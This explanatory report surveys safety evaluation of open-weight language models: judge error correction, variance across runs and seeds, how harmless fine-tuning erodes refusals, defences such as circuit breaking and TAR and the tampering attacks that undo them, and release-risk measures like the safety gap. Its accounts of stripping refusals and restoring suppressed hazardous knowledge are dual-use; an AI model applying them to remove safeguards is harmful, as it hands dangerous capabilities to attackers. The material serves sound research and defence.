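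A safeguard that fails 1% of the time is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can try as often as they like, with no provider to suspend their account.

Test requests are rarely independent. Many are variations on one template, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* tested stereotypes with 896 pairs of questions built from 17 items, and estimates that they provide about as much information as 60 independent pairs. If a model has no failures on 60 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%.

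### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so a classifier or a language model usually decides which ones are harmful. The judge's sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

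reported rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate,

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of a model's answers. Then

true rate = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 2.3%.

Of 10,000 answers, about 230 are harmful, and the judge flags 207 of them. It also flags 293 of the 9,770 harmless answers, so more than half of the reported failures are false positives, despite the judge's 97% specificity.

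The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the judge's accuracy. The true rate is 3.4% if the specificity is 98%, but 1.2% if it is 96%. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point requires hand-labelling about 1,100 harmless answers, more than many safety tests contain in total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval, and warns that an apparent improvement in a model may come from the judge's errors.

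The people who label those answers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. It adds that the annotators' errors carry over into the corrected rate.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels on 596 answers.

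| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

A developer who used the smallest Qwen model as a judge would miss 94% of the harmful answers and might conclude that the model under test was almost perfectly safe. HarmBench's classifier errs in the other direction, and its published figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. At that rate, a true harm rate of 5% would appear as 20%. The error would probably be smaller for a model that refuses in plain words, because those answers are easier to judge. A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on answers from the model being tested.

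WildGuard, the judge behind most of Olmo 3's scores, can also make large errors. In a study of small models, its labels implied that the models failed to refuse 52.8% of jailbreaks on average. When the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, the estimate fell to 27.8% (95% interval: 23.0% to 32.4%), because WildGuard had labeled many refusals as compliance. Olmo 3's WildJailbreak scores use the same refusal label, so the models may refuse more often than the table suggests, though larger models probably refuse more clearly. HarmBench scores use WildGuard's separate harm label instead. There, as Feng and colleagues found, a harmful answer can be labeled safe if it opens with a refusal sentence, which would make a model look safer than it is.

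### Running the same test twice

Models choose each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Developers often run a safety test only once, at whatever temperature they prefer.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much difference this makes. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety questions removed. They ran each fine-tuning with five random seeds, which changed only chance details of the training, and tested every version on SORRY-Bench.

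In the most extreme case, two versions of the Llama model with the same starting point, data and settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. The gap is about 40 of the 440 requests, and an improvement of that size would look convincing in a paper reporting a safety method. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores, which generally varied more than those of the models before fine-tuning.

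A higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. But the ranges for the Llama models overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model at each setting could have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs and testing at every setting that users can choose, which for open-weight models means all of them.

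Counting refusals also leaves out how bad the other answers are. For the hate-speech requests that the models fulfilled, Fraser and colleagues scored the answers with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Fine-tuning raised the average toxicity of the Mistral model's answers and made the worst ones worse. The Llama model fulfilled more requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little.

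In one example, both fine-tuned models were asked for insults to use at a family dinner. The Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy that scored 0.04, and the Mistral model wrote a list of obscenities that scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both as fulfilling the request. A model that fails less often can therefore do more harm if its failures are more serious. Similarly, hacking code counts as compliance whether or not it works. Measuring how harmful the responses are takes much more effort than counting refusals.

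### Training the same model twice

If a small change in fine-tuning can alter a safety score, repeating the pretraining might alter it more. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 existing base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models trained on the same dataset differed only in their random seed. The researchers ran the same safety training twice, separately, on each base model, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

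The models' failures were then correlated prompt by prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models fail on exactly the same pattern of prompts. The figures are corrected for the randomness of using only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models from separate runs on the same data differed almost as much as models trained on different data. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, and the resulting models differed nearly as much as they did with a new seed. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic apparently caused this variation.

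A list of known jailbreaks is specific to one set of weights. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should search for its weaknesses again, even if the training recipe is unchanged.

The training data accounted for about half of the variation in the overall failure rate, but had less influence on which prompts a model failed on. Testing a single model was still an unreliable way to judge its training data. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from the average of all six models per collection. Testing three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the typical error from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points. A study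 that compares two data filters by training one model with each could also rank them wrongly, unless the effect is large. All these models were small and came from one family, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a typical release, where each extra pretraining run is very expensive.

### Apertus 1.5 on the benchmarks

Xu and colleagues' results for Apertus 1.5 show how much an average depends on the mix of requests. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5% on HarmBench, with rates of 1.3% on direct requests and 31.5% on jailbreaks, so only about a sixth of the requests were direct. With equal numbers of each, its average would have been about 16%. For comparison, the published averages for Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.3 70B were 1.6% and 39.2%.

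Toxicity in English stayed low, at 0.5% of continuations. On PolyGloToxicityPrompts, which covers other languages, the 8B model's rate rose from 4.7% in Apertus 1.0 to 7.9%, and the 70B model's from 3.7% to 7.0%. The English and multilingual tests use different prompts, so the gap between them may not be due to language alone. The increase since Apertus 1.0 is easier to interpret, and it does not show up in the English score.

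### What the manual testers found

The Apertus team tested every release candidate by hand and could block it. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet, and because many people in Switzerland speak it. For hazards involving a malicious user, they also tested copies of the model with refusals disabled.

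| Hazard | Result | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass harm | Realistic-looking recipes from the modified copies, but none complete enough to follow or better than a web search | Fewer refusals |
| Military and other dual-use knowledge | Nothing useful | No difference reported |
| Hacking | Some limited use, well below other common open-weight models | No difference reported |
| Sexual abuse, including of children | More refusals than Apertus 1.0, in line with similar models | No difference reported |
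| Dangerous health advice | Consistent warnings to the user | Warnings not consistent |
| False claims about private people | Mostly refusals, and almost no acceptance of an invented lawsuit | Invented lawsuit not reliably rejected |

An automatic test could hardly have produced the first result, because it took someone who understood the subject to judge that the modified copies' recipes wouldn't work. A refusal count would have recorded the recipes as failures to refuse, and a toxicity classifier would not have flagged them. The team also gave early access to a security company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, and to two Swiss government bodies, including the Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

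The weapons tests assumed a moderately skilled person working at home. The team reasoned that such a person would lack the equipment and materials to make a biological or nuclear weapon, and considered biological and nuclear tests a priority only for more capable models. It withheld its manual results on self-harm because it could not be sure that the tests measured what they were meant to, and it did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. The test criteria are not public because they could help an attacker, so outsiders can't tell how many cases a result such as "nothing useful" is based on.

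Xu and colleagues also published a list of common risks and the tests they had used for them, but the list gives no test for privacy. It describes that risk as "mitigated by design", because the developers had removed personal details from the training data and used a training loss that makes the model less likely to memorise text word for word. These measures protect people whose details were on the web, but not people whose details an operator puts in the prompt.

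### The outside test

In November 2026, Hatef Otroshi Shahreza of Switzerland's Idiap Research Institute tested that second situation in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*. This is the study in which both Apertus 1.5 models disclosed other people's records in at least 95% of requests to correct a wrong value.

The test covered 90 combinations of workplace, rule language and request language, and the 8B and 70B models failed in every request language. A program scored the replies without a judge by checking whether a protected detail appeared. Adding an explicit rule against correcting other people's details reduced the failure rate only to 93% for the 8B model and 88% for the 70B model.

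This weakness is not inevitable in open-weight models. The table shows how often other models disclosed a record when asked to correct it.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen3 | 87% | 66% |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 76% | 27% |
| EuroLLM | 70% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 27% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 0% |

The Apertus developers could have found the problem by testing for it during training. The 8B model disclosed records in 71% of correction requests after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after reinforcement learning and 97% after preference training. Charter training then raised the model's charter score by about ten points but left the disclosure rate almost unchanged. In the 70B model, preference training reduced disclosure in reply to direct requests from 32% to 4%, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded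 that the model had learned to withhold records.

Checking only the final answer can also miss disclosures. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they sometimes included protected details there that they left out of the answer. Some services display or store that reasoning.

The records were synthetic and the rule in the prompt was the only protection, so the rates don't predict how often a real hospital or tax office would leak data. A well-built service would check who is logged in and give the model only that person's records.

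## Making safeguards survive later fine-tuning

Developers test a model's weights before publishing them, but people who download the weights often train the model further before using it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave the first evidence that further training can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Ordinary instruction datasets made models less safe, though less so than harmful examples did.

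Later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards substantially. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using about 7,700 safety examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 3.33% of harmful test requests. That rate rose to 32.33% after further training on 52,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and to 29.67% when the further training instead used 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries.

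Published derivatives of open-weight models vary in safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small models with the originals. Eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the original on a safety scale from 0 to 100. One of the eight was actually the base model from before instruction training, and without it the average loss was 3.1 points. Another scored 6.2 points higher than the original. Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B were about as safe as the original on average, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that they answered was 20 percentage points lower. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test whether it still answers harmless requests as well as whether it still refuses harmful ones.

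### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens helpfully usually goes on to help. Roughly,

*p*(harmful answer) = *p*(helpful opening) × *p*(harmful continuation | helpful opening).

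Harmless training examples rarely open with an apology, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely. In a hypothetical example, the probability that the model opens helpfully in response to a harmful request rises from 1% to 30%, while the probability that it then gives a harmful answer stays at 95%. The share of harmful answers rises from about 1% to 28.5%, even though the model has learned nothing harmful.

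Developers can try to extend the effect of safety training to later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The models also got better at resisting attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer, although these attacks don't test whether the safeguards survive changes to the weights.

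The other explanation is that refusal training hides abilities without removing them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found evidence for this even in two defences meant to delete harmful information. They reasoned that if the information were gone, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. Such training largely restored it in both cases, and for one defence 100 harmless examples were enough. The two explanations are compatible, since a small change to an answer's opening matters only if the model can still write the rest.

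### Which training data makes safety fragile

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that refusals are more fragile when the safety examples resemble the data used in later fine-tuning. They compared the model's internal activity on both kinds of data, then built separate safety sets from the 5,000 most similar examples, the 5,000 least similar and 5,000 random ones. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning. For the last column, the researchers mixed some safety examples into the Alpaca data.

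| Original safety examples | Alpaca | Chat summaries | Alpaca plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 44.67% | 39.00% | 27.67% |
| 5,000 random | 41.33% | 36.67% | 23.00% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.67% | 35.67% | 17.33% |
| All 7,700 | 32.33% | 29.67% | 21.67% |

The reduction of up to 10.33 points reported in the abstract matches the gap in the last column. Without the added safety examples, choosing dissimilar data helped by only 3 to 5 points, and using all the data helped more. With sets of only 1,000 examples, the random set did worst on Alpaca, so the pattern isn't entirely regular. The finding is more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can see their data than to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't know what other people will train it on.

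Training on very uniform data weakened the safeguards most. After training on 100 harmless questions that shared a similar format, the model gave harmful answers to 69.67% of requests, compared with 64.00% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. A business fine-tuning on a narrow dataset therefore has more reason to repeat its safety tests, even if every example is harmless.

### Four defences and how they work

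Some developers try to build resistance into the weights before release. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal activity on harmful text. If *h* is the activity of the model in training and *h*₀ that of the original, it minimises

*a* · max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) on harmful text + *b* · ‖*h* − *h*₀‖ on harmless text.

The first term turns the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, which disrupts the answer. The second keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

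Latent adversarial training prepares the model for interference. At each step, a search finds the small disturbance *δ* to the internal activity that most encourages a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model behaves safely anyway:

min over *θ* of [max over small *δ* of loss(*θ*, *δ*)].

Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer, which leaves later training little useful structure to build on. In its developers' tests, a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

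Tamper-resistant training, known as TAR, rehearses the attack. It first pushes the activity on dangerous subjects towards random vectors, then repeatedly simulates further fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the fine-tuned copy remains safe. In simplified form, it minimises

average of safety loss(*θ* after a simulated attack) + *λ* · loss of *θ* on harmless text.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method that was robust in the paper's tests. The tests used 28 attacks, and the paper claims resistance to up to 5,000 training steps.

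### What the re-tests found

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used these methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology. It combined latent adversarial training with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's representation of a subject. WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25% on both.

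| Defence | WMDP-Bio | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking reduced general ability only slightly and resisted prompt attacks well, but tampering restored most of the suppressed knowledge. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the model had difficulty producing fluent text, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable. Some of them had helped develop latent adversarial training and RepNoise, which makes their poor results for those methods more convincing.

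Qi and colleagues re-tested the weights that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had published. The original RepNoise test involved no randomness. Qi and colleagues ran it five times with small random variations, and at some settings the worst run produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one. They did the same with three attacks that TAR's developers had reported as unsuccessful or only partly successful. In its most successful run of five, each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score above 60%, close to the score before TAR.

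They also found costs that the original evaluation had missed. TAR lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.7% to 55.0%, but it lowered other scores much further, from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming. The model often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On other subjects, it complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2% before TAR.

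*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals survive nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Tampering could push every model above 0.74 while leaving most of its general ability intact. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

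The defences look more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Harmless fine-tuning gave the undefended Llama model an average harm score of 0.35, and CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced this to 0.26. Under malicious training, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence they had tuned against this kind of training, reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help a business whose dataset contains a few bad examples, but no defence in the study withstood a full-strength attack.

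Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied attacks, or starting during pretraining, might work better. They also say that training after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the protection from filtering pretraining data lasted longer, although Rosati and colleagues dispute how much assurance that result can provide.

### What an honest fine-tuner can do

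Someone adapting a model in good faith can start by screening the data. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, developed a filter that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. They centre the activity for each example, find the main directions *v*₁ to *vₖ* in which the examples vary, and give an example with activity *z* the score

(1/*k*) Σ (*z* · *vⱼ*)².

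The filter removes examples above a threshold set using 100 labelled examples. On a dataset that was 25% harmful, filtering reduced the share of harmful answers from 39.9% to 28.8%. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced the share only to 37.9%.

Even when the researchers screened a dataset that was 30% harmful and removed every example labelled harmful, the model still gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time. Harmful examples also barely affected the helpfulness score, so a business that tests only how well the model does its job could easily miss the problem.

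Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can do more. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the data reduced harmful answers from 32.33% to 21.67% after training on Alpaca, and from 29.67% to 2.67% after training on chat summaries. Summary quality did not fall. Another method attaches a secret phrase to the safety examples, and the operator then adds the phrase to each request. This reduced the Alpaca figure to 3.67%. The method suits a hosted service better than a model whose weights will be shared, because other users may leave the phrase out.

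The fine-tuner can also limit how far training moves the model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, compared two losses:

- task loss + *λ* × loss on safety examples
- task loss + *λ* × ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

Here *θ*₀ denotes the weights before fine-tuning. A larger *λ* preserves more of the original behaviour but leaves less room to learn the new task. The second loss needs no safety data but restricted learning more. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used a general instruction dataset in place of safety examples and measured prediction loss, not refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a more selective constraint that protects the first tokens of each answer.

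In the same comparison, mixed-in examples worked better when they closely resembled the original safety data, which is a reason for developers to publish that data. But Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping it private, because an attacker could use it to pick the most damaging training examples. For open-weight models, publishing seems the better choice, because attackers can already undo refusals with other data, while an honest fine-tuner has no other way to get the original examples.

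### Repairing a model afterwards

A business may also download a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, with no record of how. Han and Takahashi, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, designed the Safety Direction Adapter for this situation. They give the original model harmful and harmless prompts, average its internal activity for each group, and take the difference as a safety direction *v* of length 1. For each weight matrix *W* that they modify, they add

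Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*).

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* by 1 + *λ*. In the main version, each layer has its own direction, and *λ* is 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. An operator can apply the resulting patch to any model derived from the same original, and can later remove it.

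Han and Takahashi tested the patch on models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3.5 27B, on a scale of 0 to 100 where higher is better.

| Model | Safety | Refusing to help with hacking | Answering harmless lookalikes | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
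| Llama, patched | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, original | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, patched | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

On the Llama models, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss across the four scores, though three of the eight derivatives became worse overall. On the larger Qwen models, the patch slightly lowered the average because the models refused more harmless requests and lost some general ability. RESTA, an older repair method, matched the patch's average gain on Llama. It improved safety by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the patch, but slightly reduced over-refusal.

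Gains of this size are uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi also took the prompts used to find the directions from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may do less well on unfamiliar requests. They don't claim that the patch resists someone who can change the weights.

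### How to judge a claim of tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating these safeguards to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguards should likewise state which changes the developer tested, for how long and with what data.

Many tests can still cover a narrow range of attacks. Of the 28 biology attacks used to test TAR, 20 used the same dataset with different training settings. Only two used the type of fine-tuning that, according to TAR's developers, largely broke the defence, so the average in the main results hid this failure. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters more than the average. In their main experiments, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack to find the most damaging settings.

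Descriptions of the training budget should give the number of examples per step as well as the number of steps. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so a claim about "thousands of examples" may describe a short attack. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, so testers can see when a safeguard starts to fail. The fine-tuning data used in tests should include harmless text as well as harmful examples, since harmless text was enough to undo both RepNoise and TAR.

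Both defences and attacks can damage a model's general ability. A defence that ruins the model's mathematical ability is of little use, and a single knowledge test can miss the damage, as MMLU largely did with TAR. When Hossain and colleagues put no limit on how much ability the model could lose, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with harmful requests but give useless answers, so their main results count only attacks that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth.

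The format of the test can mislead too. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from guessing, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The developers then released a corrected version that no longer had this weakness but was much more likely to produce nonsense about harmless biology.

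Outside researchers could find these problems because the developers had published the defended weights. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

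## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

Enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard in the weights, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. The developer then has to consider what the model could do without them, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users who never change the weights, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources close to the model developer's. A hosted service can turn some of these people away, but publishing the weights gives the model to all of them. A professional team can then share a modified copy that ordinary users download and run.

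### How many modified copies there are

Most open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, a hosting site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the magazine Transformer, reported that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models there had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that one of these labels alone applied to over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024.

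The growth is clear, but the total depends on the counting method. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper said that searching the site for two such words found about 7,000 models. That is more than Transformer's figure for the following year, probably because a word search and a count of labels pick up different models.

These counts also don't measure how much people use the models. The creator of one removal tool says that people have made over 3,500 modified models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, according to an alert from the law firm Akerman. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but one person can download the same model many times. Some users also have good reasons to remove refusals. Security testers may need a model that will write attack code, and the Apertus team disabled refusals in copies of its own models to test them.

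### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm from how often the released model refused. Wallace's team instead trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

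On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The modified version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have learned nothing about its knowledge from those questions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

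| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Equal or worse | Not compared |

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints, and gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

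OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of a conclusion that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models, without advancing them much.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the documents that OpenAI's data filter had removed, so a real attacker might get further than they did. Many scores were also uncertain by several points, about the size of some of the differences between models.

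### The safety gap

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, offers a simpler measure in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*. It multiplies a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the proxy benchmark for hazardous biology, by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is how much this figure increases after someone removes the safeguards. FAR.AI measured it in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more, and removing the safeguards sharply raised compliance, so the gap grew with model size.

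An invented example shows why this happens even if large models' refusals are no easier to remove than small models'. Suppose a small model with 45% accuracy and a large model with 85% accuracy both comply with 10% of dangerous requests before their refusals are removed and 95% afterwards.

- Small model: 0.45 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.38
- Large model: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.72

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that knows no biology can still have a gap of about 0.2. Subtracting the guessing score and rescaling gives the small model 0.23 and the large one 0.68, which makes the difference between them much bigger. A model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero, however much it knew. The figure after removal is therefore more useful than the gap for a release decision. Neither figure measures whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon, because the accuracy comes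 from multiple-choice questions and the compliance rate depends on whether the model refuses.

Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap before training starts. A developer planning a larger model would then know that it may need to filter the pretraining data more strictly, which it can't do after the model is trained.

### Comparing a model with what is already public

A model with dangerous abilities may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe a release's marginal risk as how much it increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

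marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

The comparison should include ordinary research as well as other models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* uses "uplift" to mean what the model provides beyond what a person could put together from public sources, so a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as a baseline partly to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. But a company can monitor a hosted model for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model with the same test score is therefore riskier, and Tse and colleagues recommend setting its danger threshold lower.

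Small marginal risks can also add up to an unacceptable total, whichever baseline developers choose. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts consider 80 unacceptable. Every developer agrees to publish only models that score at most three points above the best public model. After ten releases, the best public model could score 80 without anyone having broken the rule.

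Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. In the example, a fixed limit of 70 would block the seventh release, which would score 71. But the limit works only if every capable developer accepts it. If one company publishes a model scoring 71 anyway, the others can argue that releasing theirs would add no risk.

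Open-weight models have improved a great deal since the gpt-oss study. In 2026, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model on simulated networks. A developer using K3.1 Pro as the baseline could justify releasing a much better hacking model than OpenAI could in August 2025.

### The case for release and the case for withholding

Some research is impossible without the weights. For example, studying how refusals work inside a model requires measuring its internal activity, which hosted services rarely allow. With the weights, outside researchers can also check a developer's claims, as they did when they found that published tamper-resistant models were weaker than reported.

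Many organisations care more about privacy and independence, and open weights let them keep sensitive data on their own computers. Xu and colleagues add that public administrations may need a model whose behaviour stays fixed, whereas a supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time.

People can also adapt the weights to languages that large companies neglect. In a human evaluation of translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77.1 out of 100. EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5 and Ministral 3 8B scored 0, although both translated well into several more widely spoken languages.

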